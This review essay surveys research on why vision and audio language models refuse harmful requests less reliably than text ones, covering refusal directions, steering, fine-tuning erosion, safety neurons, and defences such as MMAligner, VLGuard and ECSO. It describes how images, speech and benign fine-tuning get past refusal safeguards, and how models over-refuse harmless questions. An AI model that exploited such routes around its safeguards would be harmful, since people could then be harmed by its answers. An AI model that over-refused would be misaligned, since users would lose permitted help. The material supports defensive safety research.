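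### Pushing harmless requests into refusal

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from an intervention. Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmless image requests per model and pushed each hidden state the same distance in each of three directions: along d, opposite to d, and at right angles to d. They also counted how many harmful requests lay inside the boundary without any push.

| Model | Refused: pushed along d | Refused: pushed away | Refused: pushed at right angles | Harmful text inside boundary | Harmful image requests inside boundary |
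|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 6 | 4 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 68 | 8 | 18 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92 | 0 | 0 | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 82 | 0 | 0 | 89.0 | 51.9 |

*All figures are percentages.*

The refusal rates along d are high partly because the researchers chose a push long enough to make the models refuse harmless image requests. The comparison with other directions is more informative, since pushes of the same length in those directions produced refusals at most 18 percent of the time. Disturbing the hidden state is therefore not enough to explain the high rates along d. A direction derived from text alone can make these models refuse requests that contain images.

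The distances also match the models' behaviour fairly well. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, refused about half of the harmful image requests, close to the share that fell inside the boundary. For the two LLaVA models, few harmful requests fell inside the boundary even as text, which fits their generally weak refusals.

However, the push comes about three-quarters of the way through the layers or later, when the model has mostly finished working out whether a request is harmful. The experiment therefore shows that a strong enough signal leads to refusal when an image is present, but not that the earlier layers can produce that signal from a picture.

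*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence about the earlier stage. Its researchers took directions from harmful text that a model refused and added them to the hidden states for risky image requests that the model had answered, and for harmless questions about pictures. Many of the directions made refusal of the risky requests much more likely, and in some layers the effect was larger than for the harmless questions. Because the same directions were added in both cases, the difference must come from the original hidden states, which apparently already contained some information about the risk.

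### Which way images move the hidden state

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether directions found from text also work on images in three newer models, Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They asked each model to caption safe and unsafe images, and amplified the part of the hidden state that lay along the refusal direction from text. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones.

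But the hidden states for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal, whereas Zou and colleagues had found a shift towards safety. Amplifying the hidden states at layer 10 of Gemma 3 therefore made it refuse 96.4 percent of the safe images. To remove the component that safe and unsafe images shared, D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for plain, randomly coloured images. The hidden states for unsafe images then pointed towards refusal, and those for safe images towards acceptance.

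The two-dimensional example shows how both findings can arise. Without subtracting m, the harmful request scores 6.2 along d as text and 6.4 with the image, so the image seems to move it slightly towards refusal. Measured relative to harmless requests of the same kind, however, its score falls from 5 to 2. It is therefore too simple to say that images always push a request towards "safe". δ depends on how far a harmful image request stands out from harmless ones, relative to the boundary for images.

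### Registering harm without refusing

A request may also stand out as harmful without triggering a refusal. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies moved the harmful words from the text into the image. That move changes the wording as well as the modality, so either could cause the failure. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to convey in a picture. The researchers therefore kept the text openly harmful and added images to it.

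In the middle and later layers of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat-19B, a linear classifier could almost perfectly separate the hidden states for three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. If the models had represented the answered requests as harmless, the first and third groups should have overlapped. Many of the harmful answers also included a warning about risk or legality. These results agree with the finding that the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS are nearly at right angles.

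Wei and colleagues therefore measured the shift along a different line, from the average refused harmful request to the average answered one. Images moved the answered requests farther along this line than the refused ones, and barely moved harmless requests. When the researchers covered harmful pictures with varying amounts of noise, clearer pictures caused a larger shift and more harmful answers. If the model only needed a stronger sign of danger, one would expect clearer pictures to reduce both.

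This account still leaves the refusal mechanism intact, but places the failure between detecting harm and refusing. The evidence for it is strongest for openly harmful text in older models. VISAFE-EVAL showed that the harder cases for newer models are those where the harm comes from the picture.

### Visual tokens far from unsafe words

For those cases, the failure may begin in the visual tokens. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the visual tokens in Qwen2-VL were, at each layer, to the embeddings of words for unsafe concepts, such as "violence" and "illegal". The similarity was lower when the model failed to refuse than when it refused, and this difference was small in the early layers but much larger by the last one. The researchers call this risk signal dilution.

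Visual tokens lie far from nearly all word embeddings, so a low similarity to unsafe words means little by itself. The comparison between refused and answered requests is better evidence, but only a correlation. The images that led to refusals may have shown the harm more plainly.

An intervention makes the case stronger. For each visual token that was already somewhat similar to an unsafe word, the researchers added that word's direction to it before the first layer:

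new token = token + Σₖ cos(token, uₖ) × uₖ / ‖uₖ‖

Here uₖ is the embedding of unsafe word k, and the sum covers only words whose cosine similarity with the token exceeds a threshold. Changing 0.5 to 1 percent of the visual tokens was enough to restore many refusals. For requests about illegal activity paired with an image containing both an illustration and printed words, LLaVA-1.6 7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 73.2 to 10.4 percent. Adding the vectors in later layers impaired the model's perception more.

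Wang and colleagues also report that their method beat ShiftDC, but there is reason to be cautious about the comparison. For DeepSeek-VL, in all 18 combinations of harm type and picture type, ShiftDC reportedly cut the rate of harmful answers to 30 percent of its original value, and the new method cut it to 15.3 percent. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to give such constant ratios.

### Moving harmful requests back inside the boundary

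If harmful image requests fail because δ is negative, training that makes δ positive should restore refusal. Zhang and colleagues' method, MMAligner, does this by adjusting a small set of added weights. For each harmful image request, the loss is

loss = 0.5 log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)²

The first term is large when the request lies outside the boundary. For the request in the example, log(1 + e^(−δ)) is 1.70, and it would fall to 0.69 at the boundary. The second term keeps the request from moving too far inside the boundary, because that could garble the model's output. Other terms hold the hidden states of harmless image requests close to their original values.

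The researchers trained on 200 pairs of text and image requests from MM-SafetyBench and tested on 772 others. The four models' average refusal rate rose from 38.1 to 99.8 percent. Scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by about 1.1 and 1.6 percent, and no model refused more than 3.3 percent of harmless image requests. Most of the improvement disappeared without the first term of the loss, while removing the second left refusal near 100 percent but caused the models to lose more general ability.

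Zhang and colleagues argue that so little training suffices because the models can already refuse. But the small amount of data can't prove this. A competing method that trained the models to give a stock refusal to 200 harmful requests also raised refusal rates to between 98 and 100 percent, although the models then refused many harmless requests too. MMAligner also changes how the model processes an image before the chosen layer, so the model may have learned to detect harm that it previously missed.

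Tests on other data better show how much the repair restored. On a separate collection of risky everyday situations, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8 to 75.0 percent. The models had never trained on such examples, so the repair generalised, but they still failed to refuse a quarter of the requests on average.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the projector alone, which should have been enough if it were the only faulty part. Average refusal reached 70.8 percent, and one general test score fell by about 10 percent. But they trained this version to write refusals rather than to increase δ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the projector's role.

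MMAligner's advantage over the earlier corrections is also less certain than it looks. CMRM and ShiftDC reached average refusal rates of 62 and 63 percent in the same test. But Zhang and colleagues applied both in a single layer at a strength of 2, while Liu and colleagues had found that CMRM worked best in all layers at a strength of 1. Zhang and colleagues also used a version of ShiftDC with one fixed direction instead of comparing each picture with its caption.

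The scoring also affects the result, because GPT-4o mini, which judged the responses, was told to count a mere description of the image as a refusal. After the repair, LLaVA-NeXT answered some harmful requests with such descriptions, which are harmless but don't show that its refusal mechanism worked. The baseline is also uncertain. Before the repair, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4 percent of the image requests in this test, but only 0.6 percent in Zhang and colleagues' earlier comparison of text and images from the same collection.

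All four models have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same geometry holds in the largest models. The method also covers only harms that someone could express in writing. If a picture is harmful in a way that the language model never learned to refuse in text, the method has no refusal to reactivate.

### Spoken requests

Evidence from speech partly supports the same explanation. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio on synthetic spoken requests. They paired each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a question about faking a bank statement with a question about obtaining an official one.

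They first derived two steering vectors from the recordings. One ran from the average harmful recording to the average harmless one. Adding it made the models answer more harmful requests, as expected, because it points away from refusal as Arditi and colleagues defined it. The other ran from answered harmful recordings to refused ones, so adding it should have increased refusal, but harmful answers rose from 51.6 to 90.8 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6 to 30.7 percent in Kimi-Audio.

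A vector based on written words worked much better. Lin and colleagues kept the recording the same, added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the written instruction, and measured the average change in the hidden states. To avoid disturbing harmless requests, they then removed the part of this change that lay along the ten directions in which harmless spoken requests vary most:

steering vector = v − UUᵀv

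Here v is the average change, and the columns of U are the ten directions. Adding a tenth of this vector to the hidden states reduced harmful answers from 51.6 to 10.8 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6 to 10.0 percent in Kimi-Audio. The average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered rose from 70.2 to 80.0 percent in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4 to 88.8 percent in Kimi-Audio. Without the removal step, protection was similar, but the models refused more harmless requests.

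Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of the vectors from recordings to how the models represent speech. In a two-dimensional map of Qwen2-Audio's hidden states, harmful and harmless text overlapped in the early layers and separated later, while harmful and harmless speech were separate in every layer. Such maps keep neighbouring points together but distort distances and directions, so they can't rule out a usable direction. The separation does suggest that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless spoken requests, even when it answers both.

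The successful vector comes from the effect of a written refusal while a recording is present, whereas the one that Zhang and colleagues used for images came from harmful text that the model refused. Its success shows that these models can still refuse a spoken request when this vector is added, but it doesn't measure how close a harmful recording comes to triggering a refusal by itself.

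## Second explanation: multimodal training wears the safeguard down

When developers teach a language model to handle images or audio, they usually change its weights, and refusal depends on those same weights. The new training data consists almost entirely of requests with helpful answers, so the loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. Refusal could therefore weaken as a side effect, even if every example is harmless.

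In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on even a small amount of text could weaken its refusals. This led Zong, Bohdal and colleagues to suspect, in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), that multimodal training also weakens them.

### Written requests before and after visual training

To isolate the effect of multimodal training, Zong and colleagues gave the same text-only requests to multimodal models and to the chat models they were built from.

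| Model | Harmful instructions answered | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, built on Vicuna | 6.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.8 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

*All figures are percentages. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counts as an answer.*

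The harmless questions sound harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. LLaVA-1.5's answer rate was higher than Vicuna's by about 17 percentage points on these questions and by 17 points on the harmful ones. Visual training seems to have made the model more likely to answer questions in general, rather than worse at telling the two kinds apart.

A classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe and probably missed others. Retraining without the flagged examples restored only some of the lost refusals, which suggests that harmless examples also weaken the safeguard.

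Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They screened LLaVA's training data for unsafe text and images before using it to add vision to Llama 2 Chat. The rate of harmful answers to written requests still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent. That average mostly reflects WildJailbreak, the larger of the two collections of requests. On the other, SorryBench, the rate rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent. The model's other language abilities changed little, so the training had not simply made it worse at everything.

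### Restoring refusals with VLGuard

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, the first public safety training set for models that accept images. It has 2,000 pictures, 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless, and covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses. Each harmful picture comes with one instruction and a response explaining what is wrong. Each harmless picture comes with two instructions, one to follow and one to refuse, so the model can't use the picture alone to decide whether to refuse. The set has about 3,000 examples in total.

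The researchers tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard and 5,000 of the model's original training examples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. Before the tuning, the model answered 87.5 percent of harmful instructions about harmless pictures and failed to refuse 72.6 percent of harmful pictures. Afterward, those rates were 0.9 and 0.2 percent, and the model answered 6.0 percent of the harmful written questions, fewer than Vicuna did. Adding VLGuard to the original training data, where it made up 0.3 percent of the mix, worked about as well.

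The refusals also carried over to a kind of harm missing from the training set. A model tuned on 500 pictures, none of them about privacy, still refused all the harmful pictures in the privacy category. But tuning on VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples made the model refuse far too many harmless questions. It answered only 41.6 percent of them, compared with 80.8 percent when the ordinary examples were included.

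A result from Zong and colleagues complicates the case for erosion. After they trained LLaVA on text-only safety examples, it stopped answering the harmful written instructions but still answered 85.1 percent of the harmful instructions about pictures. If visual training had merely worn down a safeguard that once covered pictures, restoring it with text examples should have helped more.

Later work found the repair less complete than these results suggest. Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the visual training of Llama 2 Chat. Harmful answers to image requests fell from 96.2 to 3.1 percent, but harmful answers to written requests fell only from 54.4 to 44.8 percent. Training on VLGuard after the visual training brought both below 1 percent. The retrained model refused 73.2 percent of harmless questions, although Llama 2 Chat had already refused 68.0 percent in the same test. Zong and colleagues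 had measured about half that rate for Llama 2 Chat, so the figure depends heavily on the setup. The retrained model's score on MME, the test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, fell from 61.2 to 2.0 percent, while its scores on two other image tests fell by only 3 to 5 points.

*Safety Mirage* (2025) found that models tuned on VLGuard had partly learned to respond to the wording of the training questions. Changing a single word could make a model answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Low rates of harmful answers on VLGuard's own test may therefore overstate how well a model recognises harm.

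Another result supports the idea that the training data contains too few refusals. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding refusal examples without harmful content was enough to improve safety considerably. If so, much of what the models had lost was the habit of refusing, since these examples taught them nothing new about harm.

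### Harmless recordings that weaken refusal

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tuned three finished speech models, Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, on ordinary recordings. The main training set contained 6,083 spoken questions about subjects such as geography and history, recorded by speakers with 11 English accents. They kept the audio encoders frozen and tuned only the language models, using LoRA. They then played each model 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech, and a classifier judged whether the responses were harmful.

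| Model | Before tuning | After a random quarter of the recordings | Highest rate in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 37.7 |

*Percentage of spoken harmful requests that received a harmful response.*

The highest rates came from training on the harmless recordings whose vectors lay closest to those of harmful requests. One of these recordings was a question about when scientists developed the polio vaccine.

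The 87.1 percent figure is a worst case. When the researchers trained Kimi-Audio on half of the recordings, chosen in the same way, instead of a quarter, its rate was 27.5 percent. Training on a random half lowered the rate to 2.9 percent, below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate stayed below 2 percent after training on two other sets of harmless recordings. Training on examples that included written-out reasoning also did little damage to the two models tested.

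The models' general abilities did not decline as much. On a set of reasoning tasks, Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell by 5.3 points and Audio Flamingo 3's by 4.0, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose by 0.7.

A written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored most of the refusals. For one badly affected version of each model, it cut the rate of harmful responses from 24–66 percent to below 1 percent. Tuning had therefore made refusal less likely without removing the ability to refuse. Roh and colleagues also conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it. The frozen encoders are only partial evidence for this. The language model received the same vectors as before, but tuning could have changed how its layers recognise harm in them.

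### Recordings compared with transcripts

Roh and colleagues also trained two of the models on transcripts of the same recordings. They again tested both models on spoken requests.

| Model | Before tuning | After transcripts | After recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 16.4 | 9.4 |

*Percentage of harmful responses after training on a quarter of the recordings or their transcripts.*

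Training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings weakened refusal, but training it on transcripts did not. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened refusal, and transcripts weakened it more in most versions of the experiment.

The researchers attribute this to how sound enters each model. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer projector, which they say compresses speech into a narrow region far from text, where the refusals learned from text are fragile. Training on recordings changes how the model behaves in that region, while training on transcripts has little effect there. They say Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output to the language model unmodified, so speech and text overlap and training on either one disturbs the same refusals. In their account, training on text disturbs them most because the model learned to refuse in text.

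But Qwen2.5-Omni does have a projector. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that the developers first trained an adapter for each encoder, then the encoders themselves. The audio encoder started from Whisper, but the team trained it further and limited its attention to two-second blocks. *ALAS* (2025) describes a learned projection between the encoder and the language model, and Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran experiments on the projector's output. Vector sizes also rule out passing the encoder's output through unchanged. Whisper's largest encoder produces vectors of 1,280 numbers, while FlexiSLM's *Qwen2.5-Omni Audio Encoder*, a copy of that part of the model, ends in a projection layer that outputs 3,584.

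A weaker version of the explanation could still be right, in which Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors lie closer to text because the developers trained the whole model on large amounts of speech, rather than because it lacks a projector. The comparison between the models is also uneven because Roh and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for Qwen2.5-Omni as for Audio Flamingo 3, so Qwen2.5-Omni's weights may have moved much further. This might explain why transcripts damaged one model and not the other, but it can't explain why recordings did more harm than transcripts within Audio Flamingo 3, where the settings were the same for both.

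Measurements along the refusal direction support the explanation better for Audio Flamingo 3 than for Qwen2.5-Omni. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the average position of harmful requests fell from about 186 to 34 after training on recordings, but barely changed after training on transcripts. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after recordings and slightly less, to 42, after transcripts, although Roh and colleagues describe the effect of transcripts as deeper. The direction is also unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers computed it from 519 refused requests and only one answered request.

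### Models with frozen language weights

The main objection to this explanation is that image requests also get around refusal in models whose language weights never changed. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of Llama 3.2 Vision, says the company "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" while training the new cross-attention layers. It says this explicitly only about that stage, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the same restriction in the later training on instructions.

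In Zhang and colleagues' paired test, Llama 3.2 Vision nevertheless refused 76.2 percent of harmful requests when they were given as text, but 49.3 percent when part of the request was in an image. Damage to the language model's weights can't explain that 27-point drop. Freezing is still in use. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added vision to frozen language models with up to 743 billion parameters by training only about 50 million new ones.

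Llama is a weaker counterexample to the broader idea that multimodal training teaches models to comply. Its new cross-attention layers learned mostly from captions and helpful answers, so they could make the model more likely to answer when a picture is present, even with its original weights unchanged. However, Meta included safety examples in the later training, and the gap remained.

There is also a problem that applies to every model. Erosion that weakened refusal equally for text and images would leave no gap in a paired test. It helps to divide the total loss of refusal into two parts:

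total loss = (text refusal before − text refusal after) + (text refusal after − image refusal after)

"Before" and "after" refer to multimodal training. The first part is the damage to refusals of written requests, and the second is the gap that a paired test measures. With frozen language weights, the damage should be zero, so Llama's 27 points all belong to the second part. The damage was large in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where harmful answers to written requests rose by 44 points.

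Defenders of the erosion account can therefore reply that training worsens a gap it did not create. Training could also widen the second part if it weakens refusal more for images or speech than for text. Zhang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this reply. Llama lost 35 percent of its refusals when part of the request moved into an image. The other three open models, whose developers had tuned the language model, lost more: 39 percent in Qwen2.5-VL, 87 percent in LLaVA-NeXT and over 98 percent in LLaVA-1.5. But the two LLaVA models refused fewer than half of the requests even as text, and the four models differ in many ways besides tuning, so the comparison can't show how much erosion added to the losses.

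Tuning the language model doesn't always leave a weak safeguard. In Foo and Lee's test, Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request, while Audio Flamingo 3, built on the same language model, refused 68 percent. DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose language model stayed frozen, refused 87 percent, but it also receives a transcript, so we can't tell from its result how much freezing helped.

The order of training may explain part of this variation. LLaVA's developers trained a finished chat model on pictures, which could weaken the refusals it had already learned. The Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Omni on over a trillion tokens of images, video and sound before teaching it to follow instructions, and reports using about 4 trillion tokens of mixed data in the main stage of Qwen3.5-Omni's pre-training. Refusal training after such a stage can repair earlier damage, but Roh and colleagues showed that later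 training on a few thousand harmless recordings can still weaken a model's refusals.

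## Third explanation: refusal reads words and has no equal for sights and sounds

The first two explanations assume that the refusal a model learned from text could also cover images and recordings if nothing bypassed or weakened it. The third explanation is instead that the model may have learned to refuse harmful wording without learning an equally general response to harmful scenes or sounds, because nearly all the harmful examples in safety training are written.

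Some earlier results fit this view well. Models tested in VISAFE-EVAL refused pictures of harmful writing more often than pictures of harmful scenes, and speech models handled openly harmful words better than danger that was evident only from the sound.

### Searching for the neurons behind refusal

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who searched ten multimodal models for the neurons that produce refusals. A neuron here is a single number that one component of one layer computes at the last position of the input, and each model has roughly a million of them.

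For text, the researchers used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. A simple classifier picked out the 1,800 to 2,300 neurons in each model whose values differed most between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The researchers then tested the leading candidates one at a time. During a harmful request, they replaced the neuron's value with its average over harmless requests and measured

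effect = P(refusal | neuron unchanged) − P(refusal | neuron replaced)

P is the probability that the reply begins the way refusals usually do. A neuron counted as a safety neuron only if its average effect over 250 harmful requests clearly exceeded the effects of 300 control neurons. The researchers then held the neurons they had found at their harmless values and searched again, for up to three rounds, because other neurons can take over when one stops working. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds.

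The image search followed the same steps with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, all paired with one neutral question.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
| Change in refusal on material like that in the search | −9 to −33 | −3 to −40 |
| Change in refusal on new material | −2 to −21 | −6 to +4 |

*Changes are in percentage points, after the researchers silenced the neurons.*

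The text neurons made up less than 0.01 percent of each model on average, yet silencing them lowered refusal of new requests in all ten models. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. Silencing the image neurons affected responses to pictures like those in the search, but had no consistent effect on responses to others. Li and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond to visual patterns that recur in the search pictures, not to harm in general.

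When the question itself was harmful, silencing the text neurons lowered refusal by 43 points on average, while silencing the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. But in two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, silencing the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases, and the models often still declined in other words.

The text neurons also mattered when only the picture was harmful. Silencing them lowered refusal of harmful pictures with a neutral question by about 20 points on average, whereas silencing the image neurons raised it in six of eight models. Harmful pictures therefore trigger refusal partly through the same neurons as harmful text. This supports the idea that models have no separate refusal mechanism for images, but it also means that the text mechanism can respond to them.

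### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also counted directions in the hidden states. At one layer, they found the k directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs, and removed them:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h·vᵢ) vᵢ

In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. The researchers conclude that capturing the signal takes about five directions for text and at least 50 for images.

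This result is weaker than the neuron counts because removing random directions also reduced refusal of images. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing one random direction lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing fifty lowered it by 25. Removing the best single image direction lowered refusal by 30 points, 25 more than a random one. Removing fifty image directions lowered it by 28 points more than removing fifty random ones, so the first direction accounted for nearly all of the effect beyond that of random removal. The effect on images also grew with more directions in three other models, from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, but the researchers don't report a random comparison for those models.

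Pictures also vary in more ways than short written requests, so a large number of directions may reflect that variety and have little to do with safety. The study's results can't separate the effect of variety from that of safety. The study covered only the language model and left out the encoder, the projector and how attention moves information between positions. One collection, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5 percent of the harmful pictures.

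Li and colleagues describe visual safety as diffuse, meaning spread over many neurons rather than absent. For example, Gemma 4 31B refused more than 90 percent of the time when shown the pictures used in the search, yet the search found no image neurons in it. A model can thus refuse harmful pictures reliably without any single neuron that this method can detect.

### Harm that neither part contains

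Suppose someone photographs a bleach-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner, and asks for help cleaning the bathroom with both. The picture and the question are each harmless, but mixing the products releases toxic chlorine gas. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and notes that models often calculate the quantities as if the request were routine. Neither a refusal that depends on harmful wording nor a detector for harmful scenes would catch this request.

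*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test that pairs images and text that are safe separately but can be unsafe together. In one case, the picture shows the view from a rooftop and the text asks for encouragement to explore new worlds, which together may suggest suicide. Human judges rated the safety of 15 models' answers to 167 questions. The best model, GPT-4V, gave a safe answer 53.3 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 scored below 50 percent. The researchers rated helpfulness separately, because a bare refusal is a poor answer to someone who may be suicidal.

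Newer models still have this weakness. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 pairs of images and texts as safe, borderline or unsafe, judging the image alone, the text alone and the two together. Seventeen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to assign the same labels. The paper breaks down the results by type of pair for five models, which were right about 90 percent of the time when both parts were plainly unsafe, but only 20 to 55 percent of the time when the danger came from the combination alone.

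In 34 percent of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly when it judged each separately, but failed to combine the information. Asking models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination helped GPT-4o but not the stronger models. This test measures whether a model recognises danger, not whether it refuses.

Combined harm is only partly a problem of images, because models also miss implied danger in writing. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to rewrite each picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. The 16 models tested often did worse with the picture than with the sentence, but they also scored poorly on the sentences. *MSTS* (2025) made a similar comparison with two models and found that they misunderstood requests and responded unsafely more often when part of the request was in an image.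 If refusal responds to words, it seems to respond mostly to openly harmful ones.

### Declining in words and complying in coordinates

The form of the answer also matters. Many models can mark an object's location in a picture with a point or a box, which is called visual grounding. A robot might then reach for the object, or a software agent might click on it.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models 15,401 harmful questions about pictures. Each question had two versions with the same picture and the same harmful intent. One version asked for an answer in words and the other asked for a location.

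| Type of harm | Refused to answer in words (%) | Refused to give a location (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9 | 19.4 |
| Social bias | 75.9 | 16.7 |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8 | 12.7 |

*Averages for five models.*

In one example, the model was asked which group of people in a photograph uses drugs. It replied in words that nothing in the image supported such a claim, but when asked for a location, it drew a box around some of the people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, refusing 93.6 percent of direct-harm questions when asked to answer in words and 74.1 percent when asked for a location.

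The same models refused the same pictures and questions when they could answer in words, so an inability to recognise the harm in the picture can't explain these gaps. VisionReasoner-7B wrote reasoning that favoured refusal for 64.5 percent of the social-bias questions, then gave a location for more than 99 percent of them. System prompts with instructions to refuse, or with dummy coordinates to signal a refusal, narrowed the gap in some models but didn't close it.

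The experiment broadens the third explanation. Models learned to refuse by writing refusals, so refusal may be tied to written output as well as written input. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) reports another example, in which a model given safety training only on text could still generate unsafe images. It also reports that leading models could redraw famous film posters almost perfectly but got important details wrong when describing them in writing.

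### Refusals that override what the model sees

If refusal depends on wording, the right words should also produce it when the picture gives no reason to refuse. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL 8B answered every question without the instruction, but declined 32, 28 and 56 percent of the questions in three collections when given it. LLaVA-1.6 was much less sensitive to the instruction, declining at most 13 percent.

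To find out whether the models were still using the picture when they declined, the researchers compared the score of the reply's first token with the original picture and with a corrupted one:

visual influence = score with original picture − score with corrupted picture

The influence remained when the models declined to answer. The researchers then moved the hidden states away from a refusal direction, computed from questions the models had declined and questions they had answered. On one collection of everyday questions, Qwen3-VL's share of correct answers rose from 63 to 81 percent and its share of wrong answers rose from 5 to 10 percent. The model had therefore been declining many questions it could answer correctly.

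Some of the caution was justified, however. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, the same change raised correct answers from 41 to 68 percent and wrong ones from 3 to 33 percent, so about half of the additional answers were wrong.

The experiment shows that a sentence of text can make a model decline despite what it detects in the picture. Although the study's title refers to safety, the experiment changed only the instruction, which concerned uncertainty rather than harm. It did not test whether ordinary safety training has the same effect.

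### Putting the picture into words

If refusal responds to words, one remedy is to convert images and sounds into words. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for images with a method called ECSO. The model answers as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a description of the picture with the user's question in mind, then answers again using the description instead of the picture.

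The method relies on the model recognising harm in its own answers, which proved easier than avoiding it. When tested on 1,000 of its own answers, half safe and half unsafe, LLaVA-1.5 7B classified more than 95 percent correctly.

| Picture in the request | Harmless answers before (%) | Harmless answers with ECSO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| printed words | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| scene and printed words | 48.8 | 86.4 |

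*LLaVA-1.5 7B on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench. The paper states lower averages for the last two rows before ECSO (31.7 and 32.1), but its results for the separate categories give the figures shown here.*

Ordinary use was hardly affected. On three general tests of image understanding, five models wrongly flagged at most 4.6 percent of their answers as harmful, and their scores barely changed.

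The conversion to words accounts for only part of the improvement. The final prompt also asks the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way", which probably explains why ECSO did better than the same requests in plain text, at 81.9 percent. On another set of harmful questions, the model gave harmless answers 91.8 percent of the time when it had only the description, and 85.6 percent when it also had the picture. The picture therefore weakened the safeguard somewhat even when its content was spelled out in words, as the first explanation would predict.

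The results for words printed in pictures don't fit the third explanation well. LLaVA-1.5 often followed harmful requests printed this way, so it could read them. Yet it gave harmless answers much less often than when the requests came as text. For this older model, the words had to arrive as text tokens to trigger the safeguard. The newer models in VISAFE-EVAL refused printed requests far more reliably.

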